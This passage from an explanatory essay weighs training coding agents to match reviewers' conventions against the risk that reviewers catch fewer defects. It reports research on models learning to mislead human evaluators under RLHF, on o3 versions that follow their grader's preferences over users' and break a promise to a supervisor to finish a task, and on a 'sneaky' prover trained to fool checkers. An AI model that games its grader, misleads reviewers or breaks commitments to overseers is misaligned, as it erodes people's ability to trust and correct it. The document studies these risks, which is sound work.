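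In the original paper's second experiment, a model answered questions about stories. Chandna and colleagues repeated this experiment with similar faults corrected and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They didn't repeat the programming experiment. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting off long inputs is common in reinforcement learning and that many companies can't afford to avoid it.

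This reply defends the setup as realistic but doesn't rule out that the length limit made the programs denser, so the loss of modularity is uncertain evidence about approval-like rewards. The figures also come from a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than current coding agents, and aren't a forecast for those agents. The more general point, that an approval rate can rise because reviewers miss more, follows from arithmetic, and Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

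### Models that learn to please the grader

Newer work suggests that a model can learn to follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, even on questions of style. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They tested whose preferences the model followed when it believed that the grader and the users wanted different things.

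To create such a conflict, they trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents. According to these, the grader rewards list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

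R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the users' preference. For their main results, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds so that differences near 0% or 100% would still count.

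They repeated this with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. This increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on more realistic programming exercises, where the model worked as an agent. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, training made comparatively little difference.

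The later versions leaned towards the grader's style even after learning from the documents about users that developers prefer code in another style and merge it more often. If a team used an automated style checker as its grader, the model might likewise learn to write whatever the checker rewards instead of what the project needs. The difference would show only when the checker didn't match what the project needs, for example after the team changed a convention but not the checker.

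The effect went beyond harmless choices. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These results concern conformity as well as approval, since both need a grader. But developers can read a list of conventions and see exactly what it rewards, which they can't do with a reviewer's judgement. They could also test for the problem by changing a written convention after training and checking whether the model follows the new one. Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs and tested versions without safety training, so their figures don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

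### Training for answers that are easy to check

Another approach is to reward a model for answers in which a checker can reliably find mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Each round of training has two steps:

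1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

This differs from training for approval because of the sneaky role. The verifier keeps seeing convincing mistakes and learns to catch them, so a solution can't score well for long just by looking right. The training therefore helps keep b low in the approval formula.

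The benefit carried over to people with limited time, who judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. They also judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the method produces, as a by-product, a model that is good at fooling people, and a developer would have to make sure that nobody used it for that.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as about 60% and 80%. They avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns only to get the right answer, and a "translator" then rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check, with a penalty for changing the answer:

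| Model | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both | 22.3% |

The tax may be smaller than the last row shows, because Kim and Lee's version of the older method didn't let the model reason before writing its solution. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

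This division of labour would suit code well. One model could write the overdue-invoices page in whatever way worked best, and a second could rearrange the result into routes, services and stores. That would also address part of the worry about strange designs, since the first model could still find a better algorithm. But a design is often better partly because of its architecture, and the second model would undo that improvement if it restored the team's usual architecture.

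Code is also harder to translate safely than a maths solution. A program can easily check that two solutions end in the same number, but two versions of a billing function might give the same results on every test and still differ for an invoice that is due today. These methods are also designed to produce solutions that a small model can check, not solutions that follow a project's conventions. Nobody has yet combined the two and measured what reviewers find.

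### When a faster review is worth it

Even if familiar code makes reviewers miss more, it may still pay. Let V be the value of the time saved per change, p the chance that the change contains a serious defect, and L the cost if that defect gets through. If the detection rate falls from d₁ to d₂, the expected loss rises by p × L × (d₁ − d₂), so matching pays if

V > p × L × (d₁ − d₂)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the time saved is worth $20, the chance of a serious defect is 5%, and missing one costs $5,000. Then p × L is $250, so the team breaks even if the detection rate falls by 20/250, or 8 percentage points, and loses money if it falls further. A fall from 60% to 55% adds $12.50 in expected losses, which is less than the $20 saved.

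The threshold depends heavily on the kind of change. With the same $20 saving and other invented figures:

| Change | p | L | Fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a help page | 1% | $500 | None, since missing every defect costs only $5 |
| Overdue-invoices page | 5% | $5,000 | 8 points |
| Code that takes payments | 5% | $50,000 | 0.8 points |

A team would struggle to measure the smaller thresholds. By the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an experiment needs about 600 chances per style to find a defect if it is to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 52%. To distinguish 60% from 59.2%, it needs about 59,000 per style. No realistic experiment could therefore show that a $20 saving is worth the risk for payment code. A team might still prefer familiar code there, but it would need evidence that the detection rate rises, or some other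 reason.

The rule assumes that both styles are equally likely to contain a serious defect. Copying a project's habits could raise or lower that probability, p. If the detection rate stays at 60% but p rises from 5% to 6%, the expected loss from missed defects goes from $100 to $120 per change, which also cancels the $20 gain. An agent that copies insecure neighbouring code could easily raise p by more than that, but one that reuses well-tested functions might lower it by just as much.

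Training also costs much more than adding a sentence to an instruction file, which is almost free. A team that spent $5,900 on training, as Kadam did, would recover the cost after 295 changes if it saved $20 on each and reviewers missed no more defects than before. A busy project would do that in weeks, but it would have to pay again for each new model.

### Options between the two extremes

A team can choose something between a model that copies its reviewer and one that ignores her. The most modest option is to set conventions for each project, put them in the instruction file, and train only for those that agents still fail to follow. This deals with most of the disagreement between reviewers and makes conventions easy to change. It doesn't help reviewers stay vigilant, because code that follows written rules reassures them just as much as code that follows trained habits.

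Another option is to reward correctness separately from style. How a developer combines the two scores matters. With a simple average, a model can make up for a bug by following conventions. If the style score counts only when the code is correct, it can't:

| Change | Average of the two scores | Style counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and conventional | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but strange | 0.5 | 0.5 |
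| Defective but conventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defective and strange | 0 | 0 |

The average doesn't reward the model more for the second row than for the third, although the second is a nuisance and the third may be a disaster. Separate scores also let developers see which one has improved. Reward models like those in *Themis* could supply these scores.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. According to *CodeReviewBench*, hidden tests can decide this for code that unit tests cover, but a code reviewer has to judge everything else. Tests wouldn't catch an overdue-invoices page that listed cancelled invoices unless someone had thought of that case. For such errors, the reward again depends on a reviewer's judgement, with the same risk that the model learns what she overlooks. Prover-verifier training might reduce this risk, because it also trains the judge.

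Under the third option, the agent follows the project's conventions by default, and flags and explains any departure. If it noticed the problem with cancelled invoices, it could write in the pull request: "This query leaves out cancelled invoices, unlike the three older ones in this file." The maintainer would then know which line to read closely, and would learn that the older queries might be wrong. This addresses the worries about frozen habits and lost designs better than the other two options, because the agent can still depart from the project's conventions when it sees a problem with them.

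But explanations can lower vigilance too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes an experienced developer who skipped a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary. A flag is safer if it gives the reviewer a fact to check, like the sentence about the three older queries, than if it assures her that the change is sound. She might also read only the flagged lines and trust the rest, even though an agent can't flag a mistake it hasn't noticed. A separate program could use project rules or surprisal to look for departures, so she wouldn't have to rely on the agent's list. Neither method would catch a defect that fits the pattern, so she would still have to read the ordinary-looking lines.
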